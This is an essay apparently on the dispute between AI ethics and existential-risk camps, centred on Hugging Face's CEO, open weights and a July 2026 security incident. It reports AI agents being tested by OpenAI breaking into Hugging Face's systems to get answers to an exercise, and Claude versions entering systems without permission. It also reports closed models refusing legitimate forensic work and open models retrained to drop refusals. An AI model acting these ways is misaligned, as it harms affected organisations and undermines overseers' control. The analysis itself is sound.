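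The evidence on budgets and laws is much thinner. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the Zurich experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

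Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. By this rough measure, academic effort at these conferences was split about evenly, though nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the extinction debate. Policy documents can be less balanced. Roytburg and Miller say that the major international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics leaves out catastrophic risk.

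Congress, at least, is still concerned with present-day harms. The Joint Economic Committee wrote to Hugging Face about undressing tools three years after the heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement. However, a letter takes a committee very little effort and is not evidence about spending.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider one version of the argument, which holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw effort away from current harms. They suggest that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, a critic would still have to show that the money kept anyone from dealing with current harms. They do accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract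 from those harms. The premise that talk of extinction distracts from current harms therefore looks wrong for the general public, but it remains plausible, though unproven, for governments and funders.

### Who answers for what a model does

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". If a newspaper reports that "AI denied her a loan", readers may forget that a bank bought the system and decided to rely on it. The four authors thought talk of "powerful digital minds" encouraged this mistake.

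Companies can encourage it through the way their products talk. In the INTIMA test, Gemma-3 told the grateful user that it did not experience things as humans do, then said that the message "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Google could have trained it to answer differently. The goal of AGI can also hide choices. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that this puts economic value ahead of other aims without an adequate scientific or social case.

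Gebru repeated the accusation after the warnings of September 2026. Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that Gebru thought AI companies should face liability under existing laws and were instead making "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

Some people who fear extinction from AI have tried to make companies answerable for harm. The pause letter called for independent experts to audit safety rules for advanced AI, and for laws that included liability for harm caused by AI. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of the most expensive models if they neglected safety duties and catastrophe followed, but the governor vetoed it. People can therefore describe a system as pursuing its own aims and still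 blame its maker. The law has long held keepers of dangerous animals liable for injuries, even when the keepers took care, because the animals act on their own.

Still, liability works badly against extinction, because the threat of a lawsuit can deter a company only if it expects to survive and pay. People who take extinction seriously therefore also want rules that apply before release, such as licences and compulsory tests. Large companies can afford these more easily than small ones and may help to write them, which is what Gebru fears. Her objection is stronger against proposals that companies draft for themselves than against a law that lets a public prosecutor sue them.

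### An expected-loss calculation

Someone can think extinction is unlikely and still give priority to preventing it. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected loss among the 8 billion people alive is 8 million deaths. Few harms from AI systems now in use are close to that scale, and many of the worst, such as sexual deepfakes, usually don't kill.

However, a funder needs to know how many lives the next grant would save, rather than how large the problem is. The table shows how many lives a programme against extinction would be expected to save for the same money as a hypothetical programme against present-day harms that would certainly save 5,000 lives.

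| Chance of extinction | Share of that chance the programme removes | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 800 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 80 |

The 5 percent is the median estimate that machine-learning researchers gave for outcomes such as human extinction in a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite. The other figures are invented. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the two programmes are equally good when the one against extinction removes a 1,600th of the risk. A funder cannot find out by experiment whether a grant removed a hundredth of the risk or a ten-thousandth, yet the ranking of the two programmes depends on it. The grant might even increase the risk, for instance by helping a laboratory build a more capable system.

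The ethics researchers' best argument is that developers can measure progress on present-day harms. A developer who tries to correct a skewed image generator can rerun the test to see whether the fix worked. People trying to prevent extinction can check whether a model behaves better in a staged test, but they can't measure how much safer humanity has become.

However, if a hundred times as many people will live in the future as are alive now, and their lives count equally, the extinction programme comes out ahead in every row. Critics distrust such calculations partly because, with enough lives at stake, even an invented probability decides the result.

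The record of such forecasts is another reason to doubt them. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* notes that in 1963 Bertrand Russell, thinking of nuclear war, put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. One failed forecast is weak evidence, though, because Russell's odds still gave humanity a one in four chance of surviving, and no one would have been left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

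Critics also ask who suffers if present-day harms are left for later. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether extinction should rank as the most important risk, and quotes an earlier complaint by one of its authors about people who minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". A calculation that counts every life equally does not show that people in poorer countries may bear the present-day harms while people in richer ones set the priorities.

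### Work that serves both aims

Several measures would be worth having on either view. An outside tester with proper access to a model can check both whether it gives worse answers to some groups of people and whether it helps users plan an attack. The pause letter's signatories and the inventors of the model card all wanted independent audits. A shared system for reporting flaws would also help with both kinds of problem. A researcher who finds that a model reveals private addresses or switches off its own monitoring needs someone at the company who is obliged to respond, and other companies using the model need to hear about the flaw.

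Some researchers have tried to connect present-day harms with existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which Shiri Dori-Hacohen co-wrote, argues that harms from existing systems can worsen other existential risks. Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to do this, and that it could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. She later co-wrote the paper on AGI with Mitchell, who has also argued against building fully autonomous agents. In 2023 Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement against AI harms, VentureBeat reported in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, shared the statement and added that her working group on AI policy considered both present-day harms and uncertain future risks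 urgent.

Such cooperation is uncommon in published research. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for the vocabulary of each field and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. Of these, 609 (9.5 percent) used terms from both fields. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one camp. Five steps along chains of co-authors connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels had been random.

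Roytburg and Miller's own figures suggest a less complete split than the schism they describe. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent had used terms from both fields. A word search can't establish whether those authors worked seriously on both subjects, and co-authorship does not show who reads whom.

They propose joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields, and tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. They would also like ethics researchers to use interpretability methods to find the source of a bias. Safety researchers developed many of these methods to look for hidden aims, and anyone with enough computing power can try them on an open-weight model.

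## Delangue's argument about concentrated power and loss of control

Delangue fears that a handful of companies will end up building all of the world's AI while everyone else can only rent it. Like warnings of extinction, his argument depends on a future that nobody can yet measure. Hugging Face's ethics researchers mostly start from harms they can measure, such as bias in AI-generated portraits or carbon emissions, so their findings do little to support his forecast.

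### A few companies

In *China, Robotics, & Open-Source AI*, a December 2025 interview, Delangue described concentration as self-reinforcing. A company that sells access to its model can spend the income on training a better one, and the more it earns this way, the less reason it has to share its work. He thought there was a strong probability that only a few companies would be able to "do AI".

He went further in a spring 2026 interview with the newsletter Turing Post. He said that without open models, datasets and software libraries, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the big technology companies could build AI. He argued that these firms would capture all the value and create too few jobs to replace the ones AI destroys. In a video briefing to the UN Security Council on 23 September, he said, "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue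 tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). He meant that attackers may have stronger AI than the people defending against them, and that a few companies and countries may have far more of it than all the others.

Someone who holds the existential-risk view can agree with all of this except the ranking of concentrated power above extinction. Extinction is permanent, while people living under a monopoly can still break it up, tax it or build a rival. To rank concentrated power first, Delangue has to show either that extinction is extremely unlikely or that concentrated power would be just as permanent.

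Delangue mostly takes the first route. He told Turing Post that AI is a tool, "software 2.0 or software 3.0", and not "some self-conscious entity governing itself". But the argument about losing control requires only a capable system with the wrong goal, not a conscious one, so his reply doesn't answer it. The second route looks more promising, because a government or company with unrivalled AI might be able to keep its power permanently, which could itself count as an existential risk. Delangue's examples are about jobs, prices and competition, though, and people could fix most of those problems later.

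His remedy for concentrated power may also make loss of control more likely. According to the description of a July podcast, *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he considers competition essential. Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September because he thought companies were racing each other to superintelligence. If racing makes developers careless, more competitors near the front will not help. Delangue could answer that the few companies at the front are racing anyway.

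### Open weights as a safety measure

Turing Post's interviewer asked Delangue about people who see open models as a tool for making bioweapons and deepfakes. He answered that safety in cybersecurity comes from equipping more defenders than attackers and repairing systems quickly, and that programmers patch open-source software much faster than companies patch their own closed products. He thought the worst case was a powerful model leaking, or being held by someone with bad intentions, while the rest of the world has nothing comparable.

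This argument is good when defenders can patch vulnerabilities. A hospital's network administrator who has the same model as the attackers might find a vulnerability before they do. The argument applies poorly to the two dangers the interviewer had raised. A vaccine takes months to make and distribute no matter how many laboratories have the model, and a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake has no vulnerability she can patch.

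Released weights also cannot be recalled. If OpenAI discovers that a closed model helps people make a pathogen, it can restrict the model for every customer the same day. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep their copies and can retrain them to stop refusing requests. This is the main objection to releasing weights for anyone worried about losing control of AI, because nobody could switch off every copy.

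Delangue doubts that closed companies have much control to lose. According to Recall's *Hugging Face's CEO on why companies are done renting their AI* (2026), a machine-made summary of a TechCrunch podcast, he said that users easily get round the safeguards on closed models and that other laboratories soon reproduce whatever one company holds back. He also wanted malicious use to be harder and illegal. He is probably right that secrecy only delays others, but a delay of even a few months can be useful. Anthropic designed Project Glasswing around that idea in April 2026, giving selected organisations a model with unusual hacking ability so that they could secure their software before others had anything like it. This keeps the weights private, but it leaves a company to decide which defenders get early access.

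In *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026), a Bloomberg Technology interview of 29 June, Delangue argued for regulating open models more lightly. He said the most dangerous capabilities are in the leading closed laboratories, while most open models are smaller and create little extra risk. He added that anyone can test an open model directly, whereas regulators who test a closed one over the internet meet its safeguards and may never learn what it could do without them. He therefore thought it fair for the US government to demand more transparency from the big laboratories, but did not want the same burdens to fall on start-ups and universities.

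The point about testing is sound, and safety researchers benefit from it too. The point about size conflicts with the rest of his case. Small, weak models are safe to release but do little to counter a company with a far stronger one. Open models can balance the power of the leading laboratories only if they nearly match the laboratories' own models, and by then they will have many of the same dangerous capabilities. Delangue told Turing Post that the gap has been shrinking. A rule covering any model above a tested level of danger, open or closed, would follow from his reasoning about capability. It would still exempt most of what people upload to the Hub.

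A would-be competitor also needs more than a model's weights. Running a large model for many users takes a great many chips, so a small company that downloads a strong open model may still have to rent computing power from one of the large technology companies.

### Doom as marketing

Delangue posted in June 2026 that the label "too dangerous" is good marketing for an AI company. On Bloomberg he called the practice "doom marketing" and traced it back to GPT-2, which OpenAI at first declined to release in full in 2019 and which turned out to do little harm. As a more recent example, he told Turing Post that a few days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, companies connected to the programme began emailing Hugging Face to sell it commercial agreements. He accepted that some people who give these warnings sincerely believe access should be restricted.

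Sales emails show that a warning can be profitable, which is some reason to check it more carefully, but not that it is false. GPT-2 is one false alarm, about a model that could barely write a coherent story. The warnings of September 2026 also fit the marketing theory poorly, because they included criticism that few marketing departments would choose to publish. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

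Delangue answered Coxon on X on 11 September. Libero 24x7's *Davvero l'IA è un rischio esistenziale?* (2026) lists the reply under a headline about Delangue's disagreement with Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company. Musk said that month that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quotes this remark but shares some of Delangue's suspicion. He notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned of models that "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" within six to 12 months, yet he saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own development. That conduct is consistent with exaggerating the danger, but also with believing the warning and fearing that a rival will build such models first.

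Delangue also told the Security Council that frightening stories lead to poor decisions. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for *Fortune*, similarly complained that Coxon's post left people anxious without telling them what to do. That is a reason to attach proposals to a warning, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest too, and Delangue has been unusually frank about it. In the December 2025 interview he said that he tends to trust systems and incentives more than people, and that he had built the company so that it and its founders do well if open source becomes more popular. He meant this as a reason to trust Hugging Face to stay open, but it is also a reason to expect him to underrate the dangers of open models, even if he is sincere. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because Anthropic profits from them should discount Delangue's reassurances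 for the same reason.

### The sale to Nvidia

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9303 billion. While the two were nearing a deal, The Information's *Hugging Face Annualized Revenue Jumps 50% to $150 Million* (2026) reported annualized revenue of about one eighty-sixth of that price. Nvidia evidently values the company for more than its current sales. According to Recall, Hugging Face had turned down a large investment from Nvidia the year before. Huang wrote that Delangue approached him this time.

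Huang promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". Developers will choose their own models, software, cloud providers and chips, and will not need Nvidia hardware to build on the site or run models through it. Hugging Face will keep supporting open models from every developer. *Clement Delangue*, a profile on an interview archive, adds that the three founders and their team will join Nvidia but continue to run Hugging Face independently.

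Huang did not say how long these promises last, who could enforce them, or what would happen if Nvidia broke one. He also did not say how the Hub will rank models. By Huang's account, Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data there, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Nvidia could keep every promise and still put its own models at the top of the list, or make its own chips the easiest choice on every page. Huang mentioned improving safety and model evaluation, but made no commitment to the ethics researchers or to their freedom to criticise the new owner.

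Huang announced an agreement but gave no closing date. Three weeks later, Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) described Hugging Face as already bought, but a news story's choice of verb is poor evidence that a deal of this size has closed, so it is safer to treat the sale as pending.

By Delangue's own test, incentives matter more than promises. CNBC's summary of *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on what Nvidia's open-source power grab really* (2026), an interview from March, describes Nvidia's strategy as giving away software and earning money on the hardware it runs on. An owner with that strategy has good reason to want millions of people to download open models, since most will need chips to run them, but much less reason to make rival chips convenient. In December 2025, Delangue called Hugging Face "very independent, very neutral" and said it would not push any particular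 provider. Once the sale closes, the leading supplier of AI chips will own the main public library of open models, a concentration of power of the kind he warns about.

### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. People have since cited the incident to support quite different conclusions.

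Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Its staff had first tried to use leading closed models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the company's own machines. This let them finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and kept stolen passwords and other sensitive material in-house. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready in advance, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

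Delangue drew a larger conclusion at the Security Council, where he said that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself". The episode supports his modest advice better than this claim, because an open model helping investigators understand one break-in doesn't show that open models favour defenders overall. Companies with closed models could also fix part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, so that their requests get through in an emergency. Open models would keep one advantage, because approved teams would still have to send the stolen passwords to an outside company when they used a closed model.

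He also has a fair point about secrecy, because the agents came from a closed laboratory and keeping the weights private did not prevent the models from doing damage elsewhere. But if OpenAI had published the weights, many more people could have run similar agents, and OpenAI could not have stopped them.

Delangue also objected to how people talked about the attack, telling the council that human-like descriptions and science-fiction imagery had stoked public fear. He blamed the attack on a company's failure to contain software rather than on a malicious machine. The ethics researchers similarly complain that describing AI as an independent actor lets its makers avoid responsibility. Law enforcement also seems inclined to hold the maker responsible. The Information reported that Alabama had begun investigating OpenAI over the incident, after 15 state attorneys general had written to the company.

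Others saw an early loss of control. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister, who called the Security Council meeting, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that the models had been seeking the answers to an exercise they were supposed to solve. He concluded that AI models can act outside the limits their designers intended, and that they are a real threat when they do. He also described other incidents in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), Yoshua Bengio warned the same meeting about AI that works independently of human control, a danger that no country could contain alone. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that he called for governments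 to license the most advanced models.

The absence of malice is consistent with this reading. People who fear extinction have long predicted that a system with a harmless goal might take harmful steps to reach it, and cheating on a test by breaking into another company is a small example. The incident shows that developers can fail to foresee what their agents will do and fail to confine them. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the existential-risk argument concerns a failure from which nobody recovers. Hugging Face noticed the intruder, removed it, rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with the public models, and people could study the failure and learn from it.

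They can learn from such failures only if they hear about them. Barrot thought it naive to assume companies had disclosed every incident, and Delangue said similar ones had happened inside leading laboratories months earlier. He asked for global disclosure standards, including a duty to share the full record of what an agent did. Someone who expects a catastrophe would want the same records, probably more urgently.

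### The paper on autonomous agents

Hugging Face researchers Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* in February 2025, seventeen months before the intrusion. The paper argues that nobody should build agents that operate without human control. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy by how much of a program's behaviour the model decides. The examples in the table are invented.

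| Level | What the model decides | Example: an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a message |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths to follow | Sends a message to the "urgent" or "later" folder |
| Tool call | Which function to use, and with what inputs | Looks up a date in the calendar |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Exchanges messages until it has arranged a meeting |
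| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes and runs its own program to get the meeting arranged |

Their main claim is that handing over more control puts people at greater risk. They examined how more autonomy affects a list of values, including accuracy, privacy, security and safety. An assistant that only summarises email can get a fact wrong, but one that also sends messages can pass the mistake, or somebody's medical history, to a stranger before anyone checks it. Mitchell and her co-authors were most concerned about safety, since errors there can kill people. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Crews prepared for war until people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

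They thought partly autonomous agents could be useful if people kept real oversight. They recommended that developers adopt clear levels of autonomy, build reliable ways for people to override an agent, and find methods to verify that it stays within its limits and cannot override them. The 1980 example supports the case for human checks, but it does not show that each step up the scale adds risk. A multi-step agent with access to a bank account may be more dangerous than one that writes its own code on an isolated computer.

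This is the closest the ethics researchers come to the existential-risk view. Both camps want people to be able to stop a system, and both want proof that it can't get round its limits. July's intrusion shows why, since the agents got past limits that OpenAI had meant to hold. But Mitchell and her colleagues don't need to assume that AI will outwit humanity, because an unreliable system with too much control is dangerous enough. Their scale also leaves out capability. It puts a weak model that writes and runs its own code at the top and a highly capable one that only answers questions at the bottom, even if the capable model can persuade its reader to do what it could not do itself. People who fear extinction would want limits on how capable systems become as well as on what they may do unsupervised.

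Delangue's enthusiasm for agents is harder to reconcile with the paper. He told Turing Post that he would not be surprised if Hugging Face had more agent users than human users by the end of 2026. He praised ML Intern, the company's agent for building AI, which assembles datasets and adapts small models. It had passed Hugging Face's interview test for researchers in half an hour. These abilities do not make it fully autonomous, but Hugging Face is encouraging people to hand more work to agents, including building new AI, the task that people who fear a loss of control most worry about handing over.

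According to the profile of Delangue, he has called for liability laws for autonomous agents, which would give developers a reason to supervise them. This is a much weaker measure than not building them. Openness also makes his researchers' rule hard to apply. Hugging Face could ask everyone who publishes an agent to state its level of autonomy on the model card, but anyone who downloads the agent can quickly raise that level by connecting the model to more tools.
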